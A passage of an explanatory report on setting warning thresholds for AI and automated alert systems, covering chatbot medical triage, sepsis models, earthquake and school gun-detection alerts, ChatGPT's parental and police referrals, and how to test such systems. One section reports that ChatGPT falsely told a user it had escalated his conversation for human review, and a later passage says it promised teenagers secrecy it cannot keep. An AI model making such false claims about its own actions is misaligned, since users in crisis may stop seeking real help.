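A chatbot should tell someone to get urgent help as soon as it sees a sign that keeps the chance of an emergency above the warning threshold, whatever else the person says. A sounding carbon monoxide alarm is one such sign, even if the only other evidence is a headache.

The obvious signs to cover with a fixed rule are those of a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. Such a rule would be a sensible safeguard, but it wouldn't have changed the results of the ChatGPT Health test, where the system already escalated these cases every time. Rules would help more with signs that models identify but then discount, such as a rescue inhaler that has stopped working, high ketones in someone with type 1 diabetes who feels sick, or a suicidal person's choice of a method.

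Any sign on the list should trigger the instruction to get urgent help, even if other details seem reassuring, such as that the person can speak in full sentences, there has been no violence or a husband thinks it's nothing. If none of the signs are present, the chatbot shouldn't take that as evidence that the person is safe, because the list will never be complete.

Broad symptoms are poor triggers for an emergency warning. According to Mount Sinai, the ChatGPT Health study's researchers advise people with chest pain, shortness of breath, severe allergic reactions or a changed mental state to seek medical care directly. That is reasonable advice for the public, but a chatbot that sent everyone with chest pain to the emergency room would be wrong about one of the study's own vignettes, in which the patient had chest pain during exertion and the correct answer was to see a doctor within 24–48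 hours. "Sudden tearing chest pain that spreads to the back" is a much better trigger.

For anything not on the list, the chatbot still has to weigh the evidence, and its instructions can help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to judge how serious a condition might be separately from how soon the patient needed care. Two OpenAI models then chose an acceptable level for 90% and 88% of the vignettes, the best results in the study, though from a single run. The instruction targets a recurring mistake in these tests, where a model correctly identifies a dangerous condition but recommends waiting because the patient doesn't look ill enough yet.

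## When monitoring systems should alert someone else

A person using a chatbot can ignore its advice. But when software alerts a nurse, a parent, a school or the police, someone else decides what to do, and the person affected may not learn of the alert until people act on it.

Alerting someone else changes the cost-loss calculation, which so far has assumed that whoever acts on a warning is also the one harmed if it is false. A doctor who acts on a false alert loses a few minutes, but the patient may get drugs they didn't need. A school official who calls the police about a harmless student loses even less, and the student may end up in handcuffs. Officials who would be blamed far more for a miss than for a false alarm have a reason to act at a lower probability than the person affected would choose. The developer should therefore include the harm to that person in C, the cost of precautions.

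Alerting someone else also lets a person check the evidence before anyone acts. In an invented example, a detector raises 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real, and a reviewer passes on 95 of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 95 real alerts and 99 false ones, so precision rises from 1% to 49%. This would be excellent for alerts that send a nurse to a bedside, but terrible for alerts that send armed officers to a playground. To reach a precision of about 91%, the reviewer could pass on only one in 1,000 false alerts.

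A system with a human check needs two thresholds. The threshold for sending an image to a reviewer can be very low, because checking it takes a minute and harms nobody. The threshold for acting on the alert has to account for how the response would affect someone who turns out to be harmless.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and prompt antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

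The hospital used a threshold score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. At that score, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, so 88% of its alerts were false alarms. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who hadn't received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that changed the definition of when sepsis begins, and it recommended adapting the model to each hospital's patients. The Michigan figures are therefore a poor guide to how the current model performs, and one hospital's results may not hold at another.

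Even the first version could speed up treatment when doctors and pharmacists received its alerts. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland to standard care with or without those alerts (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*). The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. The trial was too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

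A much larger trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024) by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, used a simple bedside rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The researchers introduced alerts in random order across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. Staff also tested and treated flagged patients more often. However, infections with *C. difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, became more common, so the extra treatment may have harmed some patients.

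A clinician who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient, order a test and dismiss the alert if nothing is wrong. Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins, and found that it identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of the ones they evaluated. Because clinicians check the alerts, a false alarm ratio above 50% is much more tolerable than it would be if alerts led directly to treatment, but every extra alert adds to the workload that already tires hospital staff.

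### Accurate alerts that come too late

Lead time is the time between an alert and the harm it is about. An alert is useful only if the lead time is longer than the time people need to check it, pass it on and act:

usable time = lead time − (checking + delivery + action)

Ordinary accuracy scores don't measure this. A common one is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that Epic's original sepsis model scored about 0.62 on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded data from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, the score fell to about 0.5. Part of the model's apparent skill came from tests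 and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (November 2026), De Negri, Sartori and colleagues directly measured lead time for a different kind of failure, in which language models get stuck repeating themselves until they reach their length limit. They marked the token (a word or piece of a word) where each loop began, then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to raise an alarm before that point. They set each probe's threshold on separate data so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm.

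| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Loops that drew an alarm at any point | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Healthy responses that drew an alarm | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| First alarms that came before the loop | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The three probes look almost equally good in the first three rows, but the one for Mistral usually raised its alarm after the loop had started. The researchers also tried a rule that raised an alarm only when a response hit the length limit. Its AUROC was about 0.999 on all three models, but it never gave advance warning, and its median alarm came roughly 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began.

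How much warning is enough depends on who has to respond. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, 172 tokens take about 3.4 seconds. Software could stop the response in that time, but a person would barely have time to read the alert. De Negri and colleagues haven't tested whether stopping or redirecting a model at that point prevents the loop.

The lead times also depended on the source of the prompts. On two sources kept out of training, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, though the probes still detected almost every loop. Repetition loops are fairly harmless, and the same probes might do better or worse on dangerous failures. But any developer can run the same test by marking when the harm began in each case and reporting how many alerts came early enough for the intended recipient to act.

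### Earthquake alerts on Android phones

Google's earthquake system has very little time to warn people, so it sends alerts without human review. An Android phone lying still can detect an earthquake's first weak waves with its motion sensors, and it then signals Google's servers. The servers look for many phones in one area shaking at once, estimate the earthquake's size and location, and alert people farther away.

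An earthquake's most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometers a second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach someone 100 kilometers away. If detection and delivery take ten seconds, that person gets about 19 seconds of warning. Anyone within about 35 kilometers gets none, however accurate the system is.

Google sends two levels of alert for earthquakes it estimates at magnitude 4.5 or above. "Be Aware" is for places where it expects weak or light shaking, and looks like an ordinary notification. "Take Action" is a flat warning for places where it expects moderate or stronger shaking. It fills the screen, makes a loud noise even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb, and tells people to protect themselves.

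Richard Allen and colleagues (2025) reported the system's first three years in *Global Earthquake Detection and Warning Using Android Phones*. Of the 1,279 events that led to alerts, three were false. Thunderstorms caused two of them, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the other. That is a false alarm ratio of about 0.2%, compared with 88% for Epic's original sepsis model. Requiring matching signals from many phones removes most of the errors that a single sensor would make.

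Timing was much less impressive. Among users who gave feedback, 85% had felt shaking, but only 36% received the alert before it started. Another 28% received it during the shaking and 23% afterward. (Users who choose to answer may differ from the rest.)

The worst known failure of Google's earthquake alert system came on February 6, 2023, when it estimated the magnitude of a 7.8 earthquake in southern Turkey at between 4.5 and 4.9. More than 55,000 people died in that day's earthquakes. About 10 million people were close enough to need a "Take Action" alert, which could have given some of them up to 35 seconds of warning. Google told the BBC in 2025 that it had sent 469 of these alerts. About half a million people got a "Be Aware" alert instead, but the earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., and that alert wouldn't have woken someone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

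This earthquake would count as a hit in a simple tally of hits and misses, because the system detected it and sent alerts. Developers of any system with several alert levels should therefore count how often it used the right level. Google has since changed the software, and in a simulation of the same earthquake, the new version sent "Take Action" to 10 million people. However, a fix is more likely to work in a simulation of the case that prompted it than in other cases.

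The system made the opposite mistake on February 14, 2025, when it warned people in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and nearby areas in the middle of the night about an earthquake that hadn't happened. Google switched the system off in Brazil and apologized. Still, there is good reason to send these alerts without a human check, because getting under a table for a minute does little harm and a check would normally take longer than the time between the alert and the shaking.

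### AI gun detection in schools

The police response to an AI alert is much harder to reverse. Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. District safety staff review each alert and validate or cancel it. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, only a validated alert should go to the police. Other school staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

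At 7:04 p.m. on October 20, 2025, Omnilert sent an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School. Two district safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert and canceled it by 7:06. But at 7:17, the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because classes were over. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Four students, one of whom had been holding a bag of chips, sued in November 2026. They allege that officers with guns drawn ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

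Maryland's inspector general for education investigated. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation notice. The principal noticed it only after talking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

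The investigators concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand, not the chip bag, had triggered the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the bag. The student's grandfather told The Banner that his grandson was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had detained him.

Since 2023, the district's staff have received thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required anyone to contact the police. *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the students' complaint describes the other 99% as false positives. That may slightly overstate the error rate, because the software could correctly detect a police officer's gun without anyone needing to call for help. But most of the alerts must have been wrong, and at that rate a school should never send police in response to an unreviewed alert.

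The students also allege that Omnilert flagged the chip bag with 90% confidence. If so, a principal could easily have read that as a 90% chance of a gun. Fewer than 1% of alerts needed the police, so the real chance was probably far lower. If most of Omnilert's alerts had similar scores, the scores were almost meaningless, and showing them to recipients made the alerts more dangerous.

In one case, software flagged a possible gun and trained staff decided there wasn't one, but police responded to a call about "a suspicious person with a weapon". People can easily drop the hedges from an alert when they pass it on, so the message should state its source and whether anyone has confirmed it, in words that are still clear when read out over a phone.

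The human check at Kenwood worked quickly once district staff saw the image, though the students allege that Omnilert's reviewers had already seen it and let it through. The check doesn't always prevent a police response. The AI Incident Database records that less than three weeks later, on November 7, 2025, police searched Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, after an Omnilert alert. Staff moved students to a supervised area, and police found no weapon.

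Omnilert has also been accused of missing a real gun. Its software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria, killing another student and then himself. The software issued no alert before the shooting began. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that Omnilert said the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras. A survivor is suing Omnilert and the company that installed the system, and he accuses the installer of placing the cameras negligently.

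A lower alert threshold in Nashville would have caused more false alerts and might not have helped, because software can't identify a gun that its cameras don't show clearly. To know what protection it is buying, a school needs to test the system with realistic replica guns in its own corridors and count the places the cameras don't cover. It also needs to know how many seconds would pass in a cafeteria shooting between the first clear image of the gun and a locked door.

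### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised to notify parents about dangerous conversations. A human has to review these alerts first. When it introduced parental controls in 2025, OpenAI said a small, specially trained team would review possible cases and contact parents if it saw signs of acute distress. OpenAI hasn't given a numerical threshold for acute distress.

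Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens through its Youth AI Safety Institute and published the results in October. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to pause marketing it. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), testers sent 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and parents received two alerts. Parents received no follow-up to either alert as the dangerous conversations continued.

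ChatGPT sent two alerts in 450 prompts, but not all of the other 448 were emergencies. Psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, which is a lower bar than telling a parent. Several prompts can also belong to one conversation, which might need only one alert. A much better measure would be the number of conversations that warranted an alert to a parent and led to one.

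The test of newly linked accounts is more informative. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen of them, and no parent received an alert. If there were 13 accounts, all working normally and independent of each other, zero alerts would be unlikely if the chance of an alert on each were above about 21%.

OpenAI disputes that the accounts were working normally. It told reporters that much of the testing took place before its family controls fully launched, and that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours while it confirms who the parent is. It has committed to notifying parents within an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without producing an alert.

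Three hours may not be long enough to tell a delay from a failure if linking can take "several" hours. But the two look the same to a parent. A parent who has just switched the feature on will take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, and they may have switched it on that evening because they were worried. The app should tell them plainly that alerts aren't active yet and confirm when they are. OpenAI's identity checks are still sensible, since connecting a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous.

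The testers also thought alerts depended partly on an account's history. That could reduce false alarms, because one dark joke from a teenager who has never mentioned self-harm is weaker evidence of risk than a tenth message about it in a week. It would also make the system least reliable for new users, who have no history. A clear statement of intent should be enough to prompt a review, even if it is the first thing someone types.

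None of these figures measure false alarms, and OpenAI could reach a perfect hit rate by reporting everyone. A false alert might only lead to an awkward talk, but it could also reveal a private matter to a parent who reacts violently, or lead a teenager to never mention their feelings again. The reviewers need a way to account for a teenager who says they are in danger at home.

### Referring users to the police

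OpenAI has people review conversations before it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Safety is another reason to treat the two kinds of case differently, because a police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

Human review is essential because so few users are dangerous. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and monitoring software flags all of them but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless users. It would raise about 1,000 false flags for each real one. Even if reviewers dismissed 99% of the false flags, they would still send the police to about ten harmless people for every dangerous one.

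A strict rule can also miss a real attacker. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to a person who later committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Its staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for doing so. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to the police. It said it would have referred the same account under the new rules.

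That case is a strong argument against requiring a complete plan, but it can't show where the threshold should be. Nobody knows how many other accounts with similar conversations belonged to novelists, angry teenagers or people who would never have hurt anyone. To judge the new rule, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI refers, how many of those the police consider dangerous, and what happened to the rest.

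OpenAI could also make each referral less risky by telling the police exactly what the user wrote, what reviewers inferred and what the reviewers don't know, instead of sending only a conclusion. Officers who know that their evidence is a conversation with a chatbot might phone before visiting.

### Assistants that falsely claim to have escalated

Some assistants have claimed to have raised an alert when they had no way to do so. The best-documented case involves Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who spent almost a month in May 2025 believing that the world's fate was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed more than a million words of his conversations.

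When Brooks realized ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT said his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

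ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't start a human review or see whether any automatic flags existed. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team himself, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Even a real route to human help was of little use because the person who replied didn't recognize the emergency.

A false claim to have escalated can do more harm than saying nothing, because someone who thinks help is coming may wait for it and stop calling others. This false reassurance is particularly damaging because the user can't check it. Brooks happened to be suspicious, but a person in crisis may not be.

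Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly. The surrounding software could also control when an assistant claims to have alerted someone. The assistant should say "I have alerted your nurse" only after the alerting system returns a receipt, and "your nurse has seen it" only after the nurse acknowledges the alert. Without a receipt, it should say, "I can't contact anyone for you. Call the emergency services now."

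A chatbot's promise of secrecy can also be false. A Common Sense Media director told reporters that ChatGPT assures teenagers it won't tell anybody about their conversations. If parental alerts are on, or a reviewer might read the conversation, the chatbot can't keep that promise. It would be more accurate for ChatGPT to say that it can't send an alert itself, but that OpenAI may review conversations and contact a parent or the police if someone seems to be in danger. Some teenagers would say less after reading that, but they are entitled to know it before they decide what to say.

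### Getting a cancellation to everyone

Any system that alerts other people will sometimes have to retract an alert. The five kinds of alert differ in how easy they are to retract.

| Alert | Check before anyone acts | Who can cancel it, and how fast | What a cancellation can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | A clinician assesses the patient | The same clinician, usually within minutes | Drugs already given |
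| Gun detection | Omnilert's reviewers, then district safety staff | District safety staff, within two minutes at Kenwood | Screenshots and phone calls that have left the system |
| ChatGPT to parents | OpenAI's reviewers | The reviewers, but only before it goes out | A conversation the parent has already started |
| ChatGPT to police | OpenAI's reviewers | The police, once they have it | Officers who have already acted |
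| Android earthquake | None, though many phones must agree | Google, but normally after people have reacted | Alerts people have already read |

The Kenwood case shows that canceling an alert quickly isn't enough. The district canceled its alert faster than most organizations could, but it did so in a separate text message, so the original stayed on 15 people's phones just as it had appeared at 7:04. According to the students' complaint, the principal then forwarded a screenshot of the alert, which no later message could correct.

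Having more recipients also makes a mistake more likely. If each of 15 people independently had a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and passing the alert on, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of them did. With three recipients, it would be 6%. The inspector general's office therefore recommended that the district review how many people get alerts. It also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

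The district could also wait until its safety staff have looked at the image before telling anyone outside the review. Fewer than ten in 1,000 alerts would need the police. In those cases, principals would learn of the danger up to two minutes later, which could matter a great deal if they would have used the time to lock the doors. In the other 990 or more, no one outside the review would get an alarming message they could misread. A school that won't accept the delay could send an early alert, marked as unconfirmed, only to the people who can lock doors.

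If an alert has to go out early, it should link to a live page with the current status printed across the image. If the alert is later cancelled, the system should keep contacting everyone who opened it until they acknowledge the cancellation. People could still share screenshots, but having "unconfirmed" and the time stamped across the image would at least prompt someone to check.

The last chance to stop a mistaken response is just before officers leave. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students' lawyers recommend recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. They also want responding officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. The lawyers are arguing one side of a lawsuit, but this proposal doesn't depend on who was to blame. The alert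 had been canceled 11 minutes before the precinct heard about the student at Kenwood, so a dispatcher who checked its status could have stopped the response even though the principal had missed the text.

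## Testing a warning policy and repairing trust after errors

A developer can find many of these failures before release by testing the whole warning system, including the model, its prompt, its data feeds and the software around it.

### Choosing the test cases

Every dangerous test case should be paired with a harmless one that looks similar. For the heater example, the harmless case could be a couple with the same headaches in a home where nothing burns fuel. A system that tells both couples to call the emergency services is responding to the headaches and ignoring whether anything in the home burns fuel. In the weather study, Fadurudeen's 32 quiet cases exposed needless alarms in a similar way.

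Look-alikes are harder to judge than ordinary harmless messages, so the false alarm rate on them will probably be higher than in real use. To estimate the rate in real use, the developer also needs a random sample of actual messages.

The tests should then vary how people write and how the system has to answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did this with all 60 triage vignettes. The models' accuracy was as follows:

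| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Neither change did significant harm alone, but together they lowered accuracy by about three points. A developer who tested one change at a time would have missed this. An AI model wrote the rewrites under instructions to keep every fact, but a physician found that eight of the 60 had altered the urgency or content, and the researchers replaced them.

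Some test cases should leave out information that a real user might not have. When answering in free text, the models chose an acceptable level of care for 84.7% of vignettes with measurements but only 72.6% of those without. Leaving out measurements raised the number of answers that the AI judges marked as not urgent enough from 34 to 103, while the number marked as too urgent rose from 76 to 94.

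Removing a fact can change the right answer. Someone with diagnosed type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading available, so a vignette without one describes an unusual patient. The original triage study kept the same correct answer for both versions. An expert should decide the answer again each time the developer removes a fact.

A missing data feed needs several tests, because the feed might return an error, return an empty list or never reach the model. Fadurudeen cites a benchmark called *Failure-Transparent Agents*, in which an instruction to be open about failed tools cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. A similar instruction didn't help the weather assistant, possibly because the assistant got no sign that anything was missing.

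Long conversations are harder to test because the user's next message depends on the system's last one. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, 37% of the free-text responses included at least one direct question to the patient, but nobody could reply. The researchers propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model receives the same facts in response to its questions. They call this the most important missing experiment in their field.

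In some of these scripts, the user should ignore the question or mention the decisive symptom only after 30 messages about something else. The developer should record how many messages pass between that symptom and the warning.

### Scoring what the system recommends

The score should depend on the action the system recommends and how soon the person should take it. A calm "call an ambulance now" is a warning, but "This sounds really frightening" isn't, because it recommends no action. The scorer should also record any condition attached to the instruction, such as a high ketone reading.

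Scorers should judge what a reply recommended separately from whether the advice was right. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to re-examine 15 disputed answers. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one of the two AI judges about what the model had recommended, but the physician's own choice of care was among the benchmark's accepted answers in only six. The sample deliberately favored hard cases, so disagreement is probably less common overall. The result still suggests that some apparent model errors are disputes between doctors.

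Automated scoring can fail badly. Fadurudeen first used a program that searched the weather assistant's replies for telltale wording. It caught only 4 of the 57 falsely reassuring replies, and 17 of the 21 replies it flagged were fine. None of the 57 explicitly denied the alert, and a list of phrases can't cover all the ways a reply can imply that there is no danger.

The scorer also reversed one of the study's conclusions. By its count, telling the model to say that it couldn't see alerts cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%. Hand labeling showed no reduction, so a developer who trusted the scorer would have released a fix that didn't work.

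A hand check has to include replies that the scorer didn't flag. Checking only the 21 flagged replies would have exposed the 17 wrong flags but none of the 53 missed cases. Ideally, two people who don't know which version wrote each reply should label the sample independently, using categories the developer fixed before seeing any results. AI judges may do better than keywords, but they need the same check. The two AI judges in the triage study disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten vignettes.

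### What a small test can rule out

A system that makes no errors in a small test may still make many in use. If it makes none in n independent cases, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

| Cases tested without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 16 | 19% |
| 66 | 5.5% |
| 380 | 1% |
| 3,840 | 0.1% |

The finished weather assistant gave no false reassurance in 66 answers, so its true rate could still be as high as about 5.5%. Some cases involved the same weather event, and the study's alert cases covered only 59 separate events. With 59 cases, the limit would be about 6%. The assistant also raised no false alarms in 32 quiet cases, so its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

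In an earlier 16-case pilot by Fadurudeen, the instruction to admit missing data seemed to eliminate false reassurance. The paper attributes this result to the small sample. But if the true rate of false reassurance had been 44.9%, as in the full study, the chance of finding none in 16 cases would have been only about one in 14,000. The pilot's cases or scoring probably differed too, so more cases of the same kind might not have revealed the problem.

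### From test results to real use

Test sets contain a much higher share of emergencies than real traffic does, so a developer has to recalculate precision for real traffic before release. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 describe emergencies. It catches 94.5% of them, as the models did in the psychiatric triage test, and wrongly escalates an assumed 10% of the other 999,000. It would then issue 945 correct warnings and 99,900 false ones, a precision of less than 1%.

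The savings in the table depend heavily on the false alarm rate. They are based on the same assumptions as before: precautions cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 100, and everyone complies.

| False alarm rate | False warnings | Precision | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 0.9% | −6,345 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% | 43,605 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.6% | 83,565 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.6% | 92,556 |

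At a false alarm rate of 10%, the chatbot does slightly more harm than it would if it never warned anyone, although it catches nearly all the emergencies. Catching the other 55 would raise its precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. When emergencies are this rare, reducing false alarms can improve precision much more than catching the last few emergencies.

The calculation also needs a base rate, which is hard to measure. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, experts who read 10,000 random messages would expect to find about ten. If they found exactly ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 18 per 10,000. They could get a better estimate for the same effort by reading a larger share of the messages the system rates as risky, then weighting the counts to match real traffic. They should still read some of the messages it rates as safe, because it may have missed emergencies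 among them.

### What to measure after release

The developer should keep measuring after release, because users, dangers and models change. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, recommends including false alarm ratios and rates in a warning system's performance measures. The developer also needs to know what people do with the warnings.

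| Measure | How to collect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Follow up a random sample of warnings | People who reply may differ from those who don't |
| Warnings per user | Count them for each person, including the most-warned 1% | A low average can hide a few people who get dozens |
| Compliance with the next warning after a false one | Compare people whose last warning was false with people whose last warning was right | The two groups may face different dangers |
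| Misses found later | Review complaints, incident reports and a sample of conversations without a warning | Most misses never reach the developer |

Missed emergencies are the hardest errors to find. In the example, about 899,000 messages drew no warning, and 55 of them were emergencies, or roughly one in 16,000. A random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. Reviewers should spend most of their time on messages that fell just below the threshold and on conversations in which the user later mentioned a hospital, the police or a loss.

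Compliance is also hard to measure because the chatbot rarely has a record of what people do. It can ask them later, but they may say they followed the advice when they didn't. A bank can see whether the customer held the transfer, and a hospital can see whether the nurse came, so developers of systems used in settings like these can best measure how false alarms affect later behavior.

### False alarms and near misses

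Breznitz's experiments with canceled shocks suggest that telling people a danger has passed doesn't necessarily restore their trust in the warning. Mackie, citing Breznitz, adds that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. Someone who left their house and stood in the cold for an hour may need to hear both that the house is safe and that leaving was sensible.

Mackie also writes that if people understand why a false alarm happened, they usually respond just as well to the next warning. This is plausible, but the note cites no experiment for it. Mackie distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, which people may be less willing to excuse.

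A near miss is a real danger that does no harm because of luck. If carbon monoxide leaks into a house but escapes through an open window, a warning about the leak was right, although the residents may remember it as a false alarm. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that such events can mislead people into thinking the risk is low. According to Newswise, both the general public and professional risk experts took fewer precautions after near misses.

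How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. PreventionWeb describes the researchers' distinction between "resilient" near misses, which people take as evidence that they are safe, and "vulnerable" ones, which they take as evidence that disaster nearly happened. Dillon-Merrill (2020) concludes that facts and statistics about a hazard may not be enough to make people act, and that the accompanying story can change how they react. Much of this research used hypothetical hurricanes, so the effect on real evacuations is less certain.

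After a warning, a system should therefore tell people whether they had a narrow escape or a false alarm, if it knows. "There was a leak, and the open window probably saved you" gives the couple a reason to leave faster next time. "The fire department found no gas" doesn't, so the system should add that their symptoms justified leaving and would justify it again. Describing a false alarm as a narrow escape to keep people obedient would be dishonest.

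### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false official warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. It told people to seek shelter immediately and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent it after mistaking the agency's own drill for a real attack.

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) described the causes of the false alert to the US Senate on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission. The recording that started the drill included the word "exercise" but also stated that it was not a drill. The day supervisor was out of the room because of a misunderstanding at the shift change, and the software let one person send a live alert. Only the employee who sent it thought the missile was real, so requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the alert.

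The agency also had no procedure for correcting a false alert. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce the mistake on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the systems that had carried the alert. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, say the delay happened because officials thought they needed federal approval to cancel the alert.

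A study of Twitter posts found that anxiety persisted after the agency and a member of Congress had posted early corrections, which 35,000 users shared. Some people didn't know whether to believe the corrections, according to UCI News. An official-looking alert on every phone is hard to cancel with a social media post, because the post looks less authoritative.

In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) compared 5,880 original posts from the 38 minutes before the formal correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Blame and mistrust of the authorities were themes only in the later posts. The researchers didn't report how many posts fell under each theme, so the study can't show how common mistrust was.

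The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *Hurricane Behavioral Survey* (2018) provides some evidence about the longer-term effect. Of the 2,488 households surveyed in December 2018, 28% had a great deal of confidence in the authorities' ability to decide when people need to evacuate, down from 58% in a similar survey in 2010. The share who were "very likely" to evacuate for a hurricane if the authorities recommended it fell much less, from 58% to 48%.

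Confidence halved while intended compliance fell by about a sixth, so a developer who measured only confidence would have greatly overestimated the drop in compliance. The missile alert may not have caused either drop. The surveys were eight years apart, 2018 brought an unusual number of real or threatened disasters, and the evacuation question had three possible answers in 2010 but four in 2018. Both surveys also measured intentions rather than behavior.

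The damage may also depend on the type of warning. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports a survey in which Hawaii residents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a missile warning. They also wanted warnings through several channels. During the alert, some people listened for sirens. Gissing and Avci analyzed media interviews with 207 people, four of whom did nothing because they heard no sirens.

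Afterwards, the agency introduced a two-person rule and a command that could cancel a false alert within seconds. These changes make another error less likely and a correction faster, but nobody has shown that they made people more willing to obey a warning, and residents haven't had another missile warning to respond to.

### Apologies, explanations and visible improvement

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct themselves, reviews earlier experiments with robots and reports that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated errors. Showing people that the system had improved worked better, and raised trust above its starting level.

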